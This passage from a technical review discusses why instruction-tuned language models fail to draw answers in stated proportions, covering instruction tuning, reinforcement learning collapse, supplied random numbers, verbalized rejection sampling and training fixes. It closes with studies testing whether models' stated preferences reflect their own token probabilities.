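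Additional training of any kind might have caused the decline. To test this, Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen but continues training on trillions of non-instruction tokens. Its TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned model scored 0.540. The amount of training therefore does not explain the decline, though one control model is not enough to identify which feature of instruction tuning causes it.

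The format of the prompt could also have affected the comparisons, because the base models received three worked examples and the tuned models received a chat-style request. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by changing only the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then added a fraction α of the difference back to the base:

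$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. Every version received the same prompt with three examples.

| α | OLMo-2, mean TV | OLMo-2, top probability | Qwen2.5, mean TV | Qwen2.5, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
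| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

The "top probability" is the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over the five targets. The OLMo-2 columns cover only supervised fine-tuning, while the Qwen columns cover full instruction tuning. In both families, the error and the top probability generally rose with α. About three-quarters of the original difference between Qwen's base and tuned versions remained when the prompt was held fixed, so the prompt format can explain only a small part of it.

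The fine-tuned OLMo-2 model had an average top probability of 0.477, close to the 0.46 a perfect sampler would have on these targets, so its results don't look like simple collapse. Because its TV was still 0.317, it must have favoured the wrong answers on some targets, or been too concentrated on some and too spread out on others. Qwen's probabilities, by contrast, became far too concentrated.

### Whether rewarding single answers causes the gap

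Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers causes the collapse, because a model can maximize such rewards by always giving its best reply.

Reinforcement learning can make a model collapse onto one answer even when several are equally good. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two common algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, eventually put all the probability on one answer in a simplified setting with small enough updates. If one answer gains a lead by chance, nothing in these algorithms restores the balance.

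The theorem assumes that training has no KL penalty. This penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reduces a model's score as its output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. With the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(*y*) is the reference model's probability of answer *y*, *R(y)* is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. For two answers, this means that training adds a fixed amount to the logit difference:

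$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model samples at 70/30 and the two answers earn equal rewards, the difference in their log probabilities stays at 0.85 nats and the model keeps sampling correctly. With β at 0.05, a reward advantage of only 0.7 for A would add 14 nats to that difference, about the size of the gap in GPT-4o.

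Whether collapse can be prevented therefore depends on the rewards and the strength of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, a goal that a KL penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. A penalty also can't add sampling ability that the reference model lacks, and the base models in Jang and colleagues' tests often missed their targets.

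Reinforcement learning cannot fully explain the increase in error. Mistral's average error more than doubled after tuning, which its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback. OLMo-2's error also rose during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Training a model to imitate a single example reply per prompt might have a similar effect to reinforcement learning, but these experiments did not isolate that cause.

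A direct test would train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, rewarding one for each answer separately and the other for the distribution across many answers. Jang and colleagues proposed the second kind of reward but did not try it, and they had matched pairs only at 7 to 8 billion parameters. West and Potts's results on larger pairs suggest that the effect of tuning extends to 70 billion parameters, but they did not test uneven target distributions. Further training can also make draws more realistic, as training on human behaviour did in *BehaviorBench*, so its effect depends on what it rewards or imitates.

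### Which distributions a network can produce and learn

A different explanation is that the network cannot produce the required probabilities. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) tested what distributions a model can produce without changing its weights. They chose a target distribution over the whole vocabulary and used optimization to search for a prompt that would bring the next-token probabilities as close to it as possible. In the main version, the prompt consisted of five lists of numbers fed directly into the network instead of words, which gave the search more freedom.

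How hard a target distribution was to match depended on its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easiest to match, and those in between were hardest. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training does not explain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture or the softmax step might explain it, but they did not identify the cause.

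A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, while the maximum for Llama's vocabulary is about 17 bits. Wang and colleagues found prompts that reproduced low-entropy targets with almost no error, so the output layer probably isn't what prevents a model from sampling at 70/30. However, their search used the target probabilities to adjust the prompts directly, and the resulting prompts had no readable meaning, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary request would produce a 70/30 split.

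Instruction tuning also made some distributions harder to produce. In a small follow-up, Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a model spread probability evenly over 100 words of the same type, such as nouns. The tuned model had a larger error than its base model in all three pairs tested (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). Tuning seems to change which distributions a model can readily produce, as well as how it responds to a particular wording.

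Even if a network can represent a distribution, it may have trouble learning it. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, argue that distributions with more plausible next tokens are harder to learn. They analysed a simplified output layer in which *k* tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible:

- The number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to 1/*k*, so a context with five possible continuations takes about five times as much capacity as a context with one.
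- The layer can represent every such distribution exactly if the vector that describes the context has at least 2*k* numbers.
- Early in training, the error falls at a rate proportional to 1/*k*, because each possible token appears less often.
- Training text shows one continuation at a time, not the full distribution. This adds noise that leaves a lasting error proportional to (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is zero for one possible token and already half its maximum for two.

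The targets in the sampling experiments have only a few outcomes, and models of this size use vectors with thousands of numbers, so the 2*k* requirement is no obstacle. The learning noise could matter more, since it affects even a choice between two tokens.

To test the theory, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small network on artificial text in which the previous two words determined the probabilities of the next. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the network made larger errors on those with more possible continuations. Using a larger context vector, or training on the true probabilities instead of single examples, reduced errors mostly in these contexts.

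They found a similar pattern in ordinary text by comparing OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B, both before instruction tuning. Because the true probabilities of ordinary text are unknown, they used the larger model's probabilities as a substitute. The result therefore measures disagreement between two models, and the larger one may also be wrong.

This difficulty may help explain why base models are imperfect samplers, but it does not explain why tuned models repeat one answer. In the artificial text, the network consistently put too much probability on impossible words, which made its distributions too spread out. GPT-4o had the opposite problem on the 70/30 target, putting almost all its probability on one of the two permitted answers.

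## Experiments that change how the draw is made

To make a 70/30 draw between A and B, a model needs the target probabilities, a source of randomness, and a way to use that randomness to choose. Models usually get the target right when the prompt states it. Researchers have looked for the cause of inaccurate draws by changing other parts of the process, such as the wording of the request, the decoder's settings, and where the random numbers come from.

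### Warnings, examples and longer reasoning

Jang and colleagues tried seven additions to their plain sampling prompt for GPT-4o. The table gives the average TV over five targets and the TV on the 70/30 target, where a model that always answers A would score 0.300.

| Addition to the prompt | Mean TV | TV on 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.300 |
| The model's measured frequencies, with a request to correct them | 0.47 | 0.300 |
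| An apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 | 0.300 |
| The measured frequencies, described as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| A warning about collapse onto one answer | 0.52 | 0.125 |
| 20 shuffled example outcomes in the right proportions | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Four reasoning steps to follow silently | 0.43 | 0.300 |
| An explicit sampling algorithm | 0.48 | 0.300 |

The warning about collapse was the only addition that helped on the 70/30 target. But it raised the TV on two other targets, from 0.600 to 0.780 and from 0.500 to 0.600, so it changed the model's answers without reliably moving them towards the target. The silent reasoning steps had the best average mostly because of the fair coin, where the TV fell from 0.475 to 0.110. Telling GPT-4o the exact bias in its answers made little difference, so the bias does not persist merely because the model lacks that information.

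Xiao and colleagues found that the wording of a coin-flip request affects models differently. Llama-3.1-70B had an average error of 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1. The error fell to 0.12 with one of the prompts that gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The same change raised DeepSeek-V3's error from 0.18 to 0.21.

They also asked models to reason for a set number of words, up to 500, before answering. Longer reasoning helped Llama slightly but did not consistently help GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen-2.5 72B, whose errors sometimes grew. Removing the reasoning does not solve the problem either. Qwen3-8B always answered 42 when Gu and colleagues switched off its reasoning and asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

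The decoder's settings had little effect. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and tried a range of top-p and top-k cut-offs, changing one setting at a time. No setting produced draws that passed a test against a uniform target. On the normal distribution, the best p-value was about 7 × 10⁻⁸, at a temperature of 1.8. Temperatures up to 10 also failed and produced many replies in the wrong format. These settings only rescale or cut off the network's probabilities, which is also why no available temperature could restore GPT-4o's 70/30 split.

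### Supplying a random number

The draws improved greatly when ordinary software supplied the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number *u* between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked the model to use it to sample from a target. For a 70/30 target, the rule would be:

- If *u* is below 0.7, answer A.
- Otherwise, answer B.

With this rule, 0.31 gives A and 0.84 gives B. Since *u* falls below 0.7 in 70% of calls, the answers follow the target.

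Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to choose among four directions, with target probabilities of 20% for left, 40% for right, 30% for up and 10% for down. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals of those lengths. In one call, the number *u* was 0.337, which lies in the interval for "right" (0.2 to 0.6), so the model answered "right". Over many calls, its answers closely matched the target.

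Small models could not do the conversion. The next table gives the p-values for Qwen3 models by size, in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference from the target.

| Model size (billions) | Uniform digit from 0 to 9 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
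| 4 | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four largest models have the same p-value on the digit task. They probably converted the same random numbers into the same digits, so any remaining unevenness came from the random numbers. A model can convert *u* into a digit by multiplying by ten and rounding down. The normal distribution requires a much harder calculation, which the models approximated in their written reasoning.

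Gemini 3.0 Pro also handled a mixture of two normal distributions with weights of 40% and 60%. In one call, *u* was 0.639, above 0.4, so the model chose the second distribution. It then rescaled the same number, (0.639 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.399, and used the result to draw a value from that distribution.

Once the prompt contains *u*, the request has only one right answer. The model can put nearly all its probability on that answer, as it would for an arithmetic question, and the variety comes from the different values of *u*. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can identify the target distribution and apply a sampling rule to it, but not that they can sample without being given *u*.

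### Seeds and code

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code for a pseudorandom number generator. This is a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, or seed, into a number that looks random. The models had to work through the code without running it. For a random digit, the calculation was

$$\text{state} = (1103515245 \times \text{seed} + 12345) \bmod 2^{31}$$

and the answer was the last digit of the state. A seed of 1000 gives a state of 1,856,145,921, so the digit is 1.

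Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit in 21.3% of calls, Qwen3-4B in 92.6% and Qwen3-8B in 97.5%. The resulting frequencies were close to uniform, but this generator is a poor source of randomness when the seeds are consecutive, as they were here. Even seeds always give odd digits and vice versa, so the output alternates between odd and even digits.

The models failed when sampling from a normal distribution required two random numbers from the generator. Calculating the second number requires multiplying two very large numbers, and fewer than 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were correct.

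Gemini models that could run code wrote suitable Python programs, but their answers were still heavily biased, probably because the software started each run with the same seed. The draws improved when Gu and colleagues told the models to use the current time as the seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, while the 2.5 models sometimes left it out. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

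### Random numbers that the model picks itself

Bias returned when the model had to generate the random number itself. Gu and colleagues found that models asked to pick their own seed favoured certain seeds. Jang and colleagues measured a similar failure with their sampling-algorithm prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write a random *u* between 0 and 1 and choose the answer whose interval contained it. They collected 200 replies for each of five targets.

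| Target | Range of *u* | Answers that followed from *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.23–0.65 | 100% |
| Fair coin | 0.12–0.74 | 99.5% |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.12–0.82 | 97.5% |
| 1–5, equally likely | 0.12–0.87 | 37.5% |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12–0.65 | 20.0% |

On the 70/30 target, GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but its *u* never reached 0.7, so the rule always gave A. On the last two targets, it usually gave an answer that didn't follow from the *u* it had written, so a perfectly random *u* alone would not have fixed those draws.

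The bias appears without any sampling algorithm. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's answers were much less concentrated. Its most common answer, 73, made up 11% of its replies.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

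Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw from a target distribution by filtering outcomes from one that is easier to sample, called the proposal distribution. A program proposes an outcome, then either accepts it with a certain probability or rejects it and proposes another. Xiao and colleagues adapted this method to language models and called it verbalized rejection sampling. Each prompt describes the target and proposal distributions and gives one proposed outcome. The model then replies T to accept it or F to reject it.

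Let *p* be the target probability of a 1 and *q* the probability that the program proposes a 1. The acceptance probabilities are

$$A(1)=\frac{p}{Mq},\qquad A(0)=\frac{1-p}{M(1-q)},\qquad M=\max\left(\frac{p}{q},\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)$$

The constant *M* keeps both acceptance probabilities at or below 1. For *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, *M* is the larger of 0.6 and 1.4, which is 1.4. The model should therefore accept a proposed 1 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429, and always accept a proposed 0.

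Suppose the program proposes 500 ones and 500 zeros. A perfect model accepts about 214 of the ones and all of the zeros. Ones then make up 214/714 of the accepted outcomes, or 30%.

This method reduces the effect of an error in the model's decisions. If the model accepts ones with probability 0.529 instead of 0.429, it keeps about 264 of them, and their share rises from 30% to 264/764, or 34.6%. The acceptance error of 0.10 shifts the share by only about 0.046, whereas the same error in a direct draw would shift it by 0.10.

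The zeros account for this difference, because the model always accepts them and needs no randomness to do so. With *q* = 0.5 and an error *e* in the uncertain decision, the exact shift is

$$\frac{e}{(1+A)(1+A+e)}$$

where *A* is the correct acceptance probability. The denominator is greater than 1 for any uncertain decision, so the shift is always smaller than the error. This assumes that the model makes no mistakes on the outcome it should always accept, which Xiao and colleagues found to be approximately true.

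They also proved a more general bound. If the model's acceptance probability for the uncertain outcome is wrong by at most *c*, and the program proposes that outcome with probability *Q*, then

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{QMc}{1-QMc}$$

In the example, *QM* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.10, so the TV is at most about 0.075. The bound guarantees an improvement over a direct draw with the same maximum error as long as *c* is below 1/(*QM*) − 1, which is 0.43 here. For a target of 10% ones, that limit falls to 0.11. The bound is conservative, since the exact formula shows that when *q* is 0.5, the method still reduces errors even if *c* is above the limit.

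### How much the method helped, and why

Xiao and colleagues reused the 101 values of *p* and the four wordings from their test of direct draws. They collected 100 accepted outcomes for each combination, always using *q* = 0.5. The table gives the average TV.

| Model | Direct draws | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
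| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A perfect sampler would score about 0.03, so three of the models came fairly close. The method needs at most two calls per accepted outcome on average. It helped less on a harder target, the number of ones in five coin flips, where Llama's average error fell from 0.37 to 0.25.

The new wording, rather than the filtering, might have caused the improvement. To check, Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1 and chose the target so that the correct acceptance probability took the same 101 values. The model's T or F was then equivalent to a reworded direct draw. Llama's average error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for ordinary direct draws and 0.06 for the full method. GPT-4.1-nano's error rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The wording helped some models, but it can't explain the whole improvement.

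Better arithmetic did not explain it either. Llama often left *M* out of its calculation. When the prompt told it to include *M*, its error rose from 0.12 to 0.18 in the fixed-proposal test and from 0.06 to 0.07 with the full method.

One of Llama's replies suggests a possible reason. The target was 75% ones and the proposed outcome was a 0. Llama correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third, wrote that it had no random number generator, and rejected the outcome because one third is less than a half. A model that applies a fixed cut-off to the right probability makes the same choice every time, just like a model that always answers A on a 70/30 target.

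One objection is that the outside software that supplies the proposals could have made the whole draw itself. Xiao and colleagues reply that classical rejection sampling also starts from outside proposals, and that the model still has to make the acceptance decision at random. The proposals don't have to be random, since a program could submit equal numbers of ones and zeros.

The proposals could reduce error on their own, even if a model always made the same decision for a given target and proposed outcome. For a target below 50% ones, such a model would either reject every proposed 1, producing 0% ones, or accept every proposed 1, producing 50%. The same argument applies in reverse to targets above 50%. If the model always made the better choice, its average error over all targets would be 0.125, compared with 0.25 for direct draws that always return the more probable outcome.

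All four models scored below 0.125, so their decisions must have varied in a useful way. The proposals reduce how accurate the model needs to be, but the model still contributes some of the randomness. The method is hard to justify as a practical tool when ordinary software is available. Xiao and colleagues intend it for systems without it and as a way to study what models can do by themselves.

### Draws with earlier answers in view

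Gu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits in separate calls, listing all its earlier answers in each new request. The distribution of digits became close to uniform, but the model tended to avoid digits it had given in about the last ten draws.

When the prompt included only the most recent answer, the digits remained biased. The model mostly alternated between low digits (1 or 2) and 7. In several examples, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the earlier answers were irrelevant, but the overall pattern showed that they affected its choices.

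As with a one-reply list, good overall frequencies don't show that the model's token probabilities have become correct for any single draw.

With this method, Gemini's draws from a normal distribution improved but still did not match the target distribution, and Qwen3-32B remained biased even on digits. The method is also slow because each call has to wait for the one before it.

### Varying the prompt between calls

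Jang and colleagues varied survey prompts to make simulated respondents less rigid. For each call, a program randomly chose one of 36 prompt versions, which combined four orders of the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three positions for the persona. They call this method Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after an earlier way of simulating survey respondents. On the 100 survey items they had used to compare pooled personas with stated distributions, GPT-4o's average TV fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

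In tests of each component on 13 of the items, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the full improvement, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Moving the persona added almost nothing. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and the start of the prompt gave only 13%.

Almost any extra variety brings a collapsed set of answers closer to a survey result, so the lower TV alone doesn't show that the new answers are realistic. Jang and colleagues therefore checked where the answers moved. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the TV between its pooled answers and its own stated distribution fell from 0.507 to 0.291. The pooled answers were then closer to that distribution than to an even spread (TV 0.360). For GPT-4o, the correlation of the simulated differences between Democrats and Republicans with the real ones rose from 0.573 to 0.678.

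The method does not always help. On eight two-option questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's TV from 0.150 to 0.222. The design does not ensure that the right share of the 36 versions leads to each answer.

The program's choice of prompt supplies much of the variation, as the outside *u* does in the conversion experiments. In those experiments an explicit rule determines the right answer from *u*, whereas the order of the options should not affect a respondent's opinion. The improvement depends on the model's sensitivity to irrelevant details, which Jang and colleagues do not explain. Still, the improvement shows that the model can give other plausible answers that a single fixed prompt rarely produces.

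### Verbalized Sampling and random strings

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling in 2025 to make models' replies more varied. They prompt a model to write several possible replies with a probability for each. Jang and colleagues applied the method to the same 100 survey items and got a TV of 0.23, compared with 0.22 for their own request for a stated distribution. The difference was not statistically significant, and they regard the two as essentially the same query.

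Verbalized Sampling has the model describe the distribution instead of drawing from it, and ordinary software can then sample from that description. Its success is further evidence that the model can provide the distribution. It does not help show where a direct draw goes wrong, because the model no longer makes one.

Random-string prompting is more informative than supplying an outside random number, because the model makes the draw itself. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Misaki and Akiba had models write a random string and then convert it into an answer by a fixed rule. They report that highly capable models matched the target probabilities almost ideally, and that the randomness improved as the models wrote longer reasoning.

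This seems to contradict the finding that models choose biased seeds. But a long string can contain enough randomness even if every character is biased. Suppose a model writes ten characters independently, and each has an odd code number with probability 0.7. The sum of the codes is even with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+(1-2\times0.7)^{10}\right) \approx 0.50005$$

The sum is therefore almost equally likely to be even or odd, although each character is biased 70/30. Real characters are not independent, so a model would need a longer string for the same result. A single number such as 0.46 gives the decoder far fewer choices to combine, especially if the model generates certain numbers much more often than others.

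If this explanation is right, the decoder already supplies enough randomness while the model writes the string, and the fixed rule passes that randomness on to the answer. In a direct 70/30 draw, A has nearly all the probability, so the decoder almost always picks it. Random-string prompting is only a partial remedy. Baldelli and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on the model and on whether the model followed the procedure. It also takes more computation for each draw.

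### Training models to sample

Researchers can also train a model to give the right token probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to produce single random numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution. They used two training methods, one that compared the model's next-token probabilities with the correct ones and another that had the model imitate numbers software had drawn from the target distribution.

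Both versions greatly reduced the error on six kinds of distribution that the training had left out. They also improved the responses to some requests without numbers. Before training, Qwen3-14B put about 80% of its probability on Wednesday when asked for a random weekday. Training reduced this to about 40%, which is still well above an even share. The main drawback was lower scores on a test of arithmetic word problems.

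The models improved without receiving random numbers in the prompt or writing long strings. This suggests that incorrect token probabilities cause much of the sampling error, and that a network can learn better ones. The imitation version succeeded with one answer per training example, and the answers to the same prompt varied in the right proportions across examples. Training on single replies therefore does not always cause collapse.

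Gu and colleagues point out that such training could weaken a general-purpose model's other abilities, and that later training could undo its effect on variety. Jang and colleagues found that sampling error increased at each stage of OLMo-2's tuning, which fits the second concern.

### Random numbers or token probabilities

Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to random number generation. Their main evidence is that capable models convert a supplied number correctly but do badly when they have to choose one themselves. GPT-4o's replies on the 70/30 target fit this account well, since the model applied the sampling rule correctly in all 200 replies and erred only in choosing *u*.

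Jang and colleagues reach a different diagnosis: "The failure is calibration, not randomness". Here "calibration" means correct token probabilities. The decoder already chooses at random, so the network only has to give A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, but GPT-4o gives A nearly all the probability. The increase in error during instruction tuning supports this diagnosis, because tuning changes the network's probabilities but not how the decoder chooses. The training results of Baldelli and colleagues also support it.

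Jang and colleagues' diagnosis also fits measurements by Gu and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B's token probabilities were already far from uniform before the decoder selected a token.

The two accounts mostly describe the same problem at different points in a reply. When a model writes "0.46" as its random number, the decoder picks those digits from token probabilities, just as it picks A or B in a direct answer. If the model always produces numbers below 0.7, its token probabilities for the digits are wrong. Jang and colleagues call the model's ability to produce random numbers "broken", so they accept much of what Gu and colleagues observed.

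The conversion experiments cannot show which account is correct, because both predict that supplying *u* will improve the draws. With *u* supplied, the model doesn't have to generate a random number or divide its probability between several answers.

"Incorrect token probabilities" is the more general description because it covers both direct answers and numbers chosen during reasoning. "Poor random-number generation" describes models that reason first more specifically, because they choose an answer while reasoning, before the final token.

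Neither description fully covers the cases in which GPT-4o wrote a value of *u* and then did not use it. In those cases, a better random number would not have been enough. The conversion results for larger Qwen3 models suggest that models that reason at length can avoid this mistake on simple targets, but the two studies used different prompts and different models.

Because their diagnoses differ, Gu and colleagues favour an outside sampler, which can work with existing models, while Jang and colleagues want to change the training objective so that models give better probabilities. Two experiments would help separate the remaining causes. The first is to give GPT-4o an outside *u* in Jang and colleagues' algorithm prompt and see which of the five targets it then matches. The second is to train a model only on direct draws between named options, then test whether the random numbers it writes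 during reasoning also become more uniform.

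## Whether stated answers track a model's own token probabilities

When GPT-4o states a 70% probability for A and then answers A in every call, the 70% does not come from its own output probabilities, which put A above 99.999%. But the request for a description was about the target distribution, for which 70% was correct, so a model with perfect access to its own token probabilities would have given the same reply. The describe–sample gap therefore doesn't show that a model lacks this access. A test of access has to compare a model's answers with its own probabilities, case by case, and rule out other ways of arriving at the same answers.

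### Where a stated number can come from

A probability that a model writes down has three possible sources:

- The prompt or general knowledge. The model copies the 70% from the request, or recalls how a group of people answered a survey.
- An internal read-out. The internal activity that produces the token probabilities also influences the number the model writes. A change in that activity would change the number even if the text stayed the same.
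- Working out what it would say. The model predicts its own answer as it would predict another model's, from facts about language models or from text it has already written. It might also begin to compute the answer it would give and then describe the result.

A model's correct answer about its own probabilities could come from more than one source. Suppose a researcher asked GPT-4o how often it would answer A to the 70/30 request, and it replied "almost always". It might have based this on its internal activity, or on research papers in its training data reporting that language models usually return the more probable option. Any other model trained on the same papers could give the same reply. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that neither an outside observer nor a very similar model could supply equally well.

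Even when a model correctly reports its internal activity, the report may depend only on the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models read a prompt that contradicted a fact they knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. After some labelled examples, each model had to predict which of three labels described how strongly its own internal activity favoured the true answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the model's input embeddings for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. Since the classifier did this without access to the model's later activity, the model's score is not evidence that the model can access that activity.

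### Comparing answers with string probabilities

Linguists study people's knowledge of grammar by asking them whether sentences sound right, and some researchers have put the same questions to language models. In *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* (2023), Hu and Levy argued against treating the answers as a measure of a model's grammatical knowledge, because answering a question also requires other skills. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves.

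Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used both methods to test for privileged access. They studied 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families:

1. They collected 1,048 pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is".
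2. They measured each model's direct preference, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences.
3. They asked the model about the same sentences with eight different prompts, each of which called for the reply "1" or "2". The difference between the log-probabilities of these replies gave the model's stated preference. When a prompt showed both sentences, they averaged over the two orders.
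4. They correlated stated preferences with direct preferences across the sentence pairs, both within one model and between different models.

In symbols, the two preferences are

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2), \qquad \Delta_{\text{stated}} = \log P(\text{"1"}) - \log P(\text{"2"})$$

where S₁ and S₂ are the sentences and "1" stands for S₁. Five of the eight prompts ask about English, for example which sentence is grammatically correct. The other three ask which sentence the model itself would produce.

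Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared string probabilities, while larger models did better when asked. If the larger models report poorly on themselves, it can't be because they are unable to follow the question.

Two accurate methods will often agree by chance, so Song, Hu and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was around 0.25 across models and prompts. If each method were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only about 81%.

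Low agreement can occur without a failure of self-report, because a model may be answering a question about English rather than about its own probabilities. For example, it may correctly say that "are" is grammatical even though its probabilities slightly favour "is". However, kappa was generally low across the prompts, which suggests that asking models about their own output did not bring the two methods much closer.

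### Why predicting itself best is not enough

Even if the two methods often disagree, a model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities. This would not prove privileged access. A model's training data and design shape both its answers and its probabilities, so the two should match more closely than they would for models with different training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result, that models tend to predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but the same problem applies because the other models were quite different.

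The best control is a nearly identical model. OLMo-2, for example, has released versions trained on the same data in different random orders. If a model's stated answers draw on its own token probabilities, they should fit those probabilities better than they fit another version's.

To extend the comparison to all 21 models, Song, Hu and Mahowald used a regression:

$$r(\text{stated}_A,\text{direct}_B) = b_0 + b_1\, r(\text{direct}_A,\text{direct}_B) + c_{AB}$$

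The left side is the correlation between model A's stated preferences and model B's direct ones. The term with *b*₁ adjusts for how similar the two models' direct preferences are. The last term, *c*, depends on the relation between the models and is 0 when A and B are the same model. Privileged access would make *c* negative for every other kind of pair.

The researchers ran this analysis on 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right can show little difference. On these, a model's stated preferences correlated at only about 0.14 on average with its own direct preferences. The correlation with unrelated models was about 0.03 lower. After the adjustment for similarity, *c* was close to 0 for siblings (0.004) and for base and tuned versions of the same model (0.020). It was significantly positive for other models in the same family (0.052) and for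 unrelated models (0.050), the opposite of what privileged access predicts.

The values are positive because all the models have learned roughly the same grammar. One model's answers therefore still fit an unrelated model's probabilities fairly well, and the fit declines more slowly than similarity does. The positive values don't mean that models have better access to other models' probabilities than to their own.

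### Predicting the next word

A model doesn't have to compute the probability of a whole sentence at any step, so its failure to report that probability is weak evidence that it lacks access to simpler quantities. In their second experiment, Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models about the next word instead. Each item consisted of the beginning of a sentence and two possible final words of similar frequency, such as "base" and "untrained" for a sentence about the use of olive oil in cosmetics.

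The study used 1,000 items of each of four kinds: sentences from Wikipedia, sentences from recent news, nonsense sentences, and strings of random words. The Wikipedia and news sentences have a sensible final word, and both methods almost always yielded it. The other two kinds have no right answer, so different models' preferences should agree less on them, which makes it easier to test whether a model's stated answers track its own probabilities.

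The next table covers only the OLMo models, the ones with siblings. The middle column shows the average correlation between a model's stated preferences and the direct preferences of the other OLMo models. The last column shows how much that correlation changes when both sets of preferences come from the same model.

| Items | Correlation with other OLMo models | Difference for the model itself |
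|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The regression over all 21 models gave the same result as in the grammar experiment, and so did a separate analysis of the models with at least 70 billion parameters.

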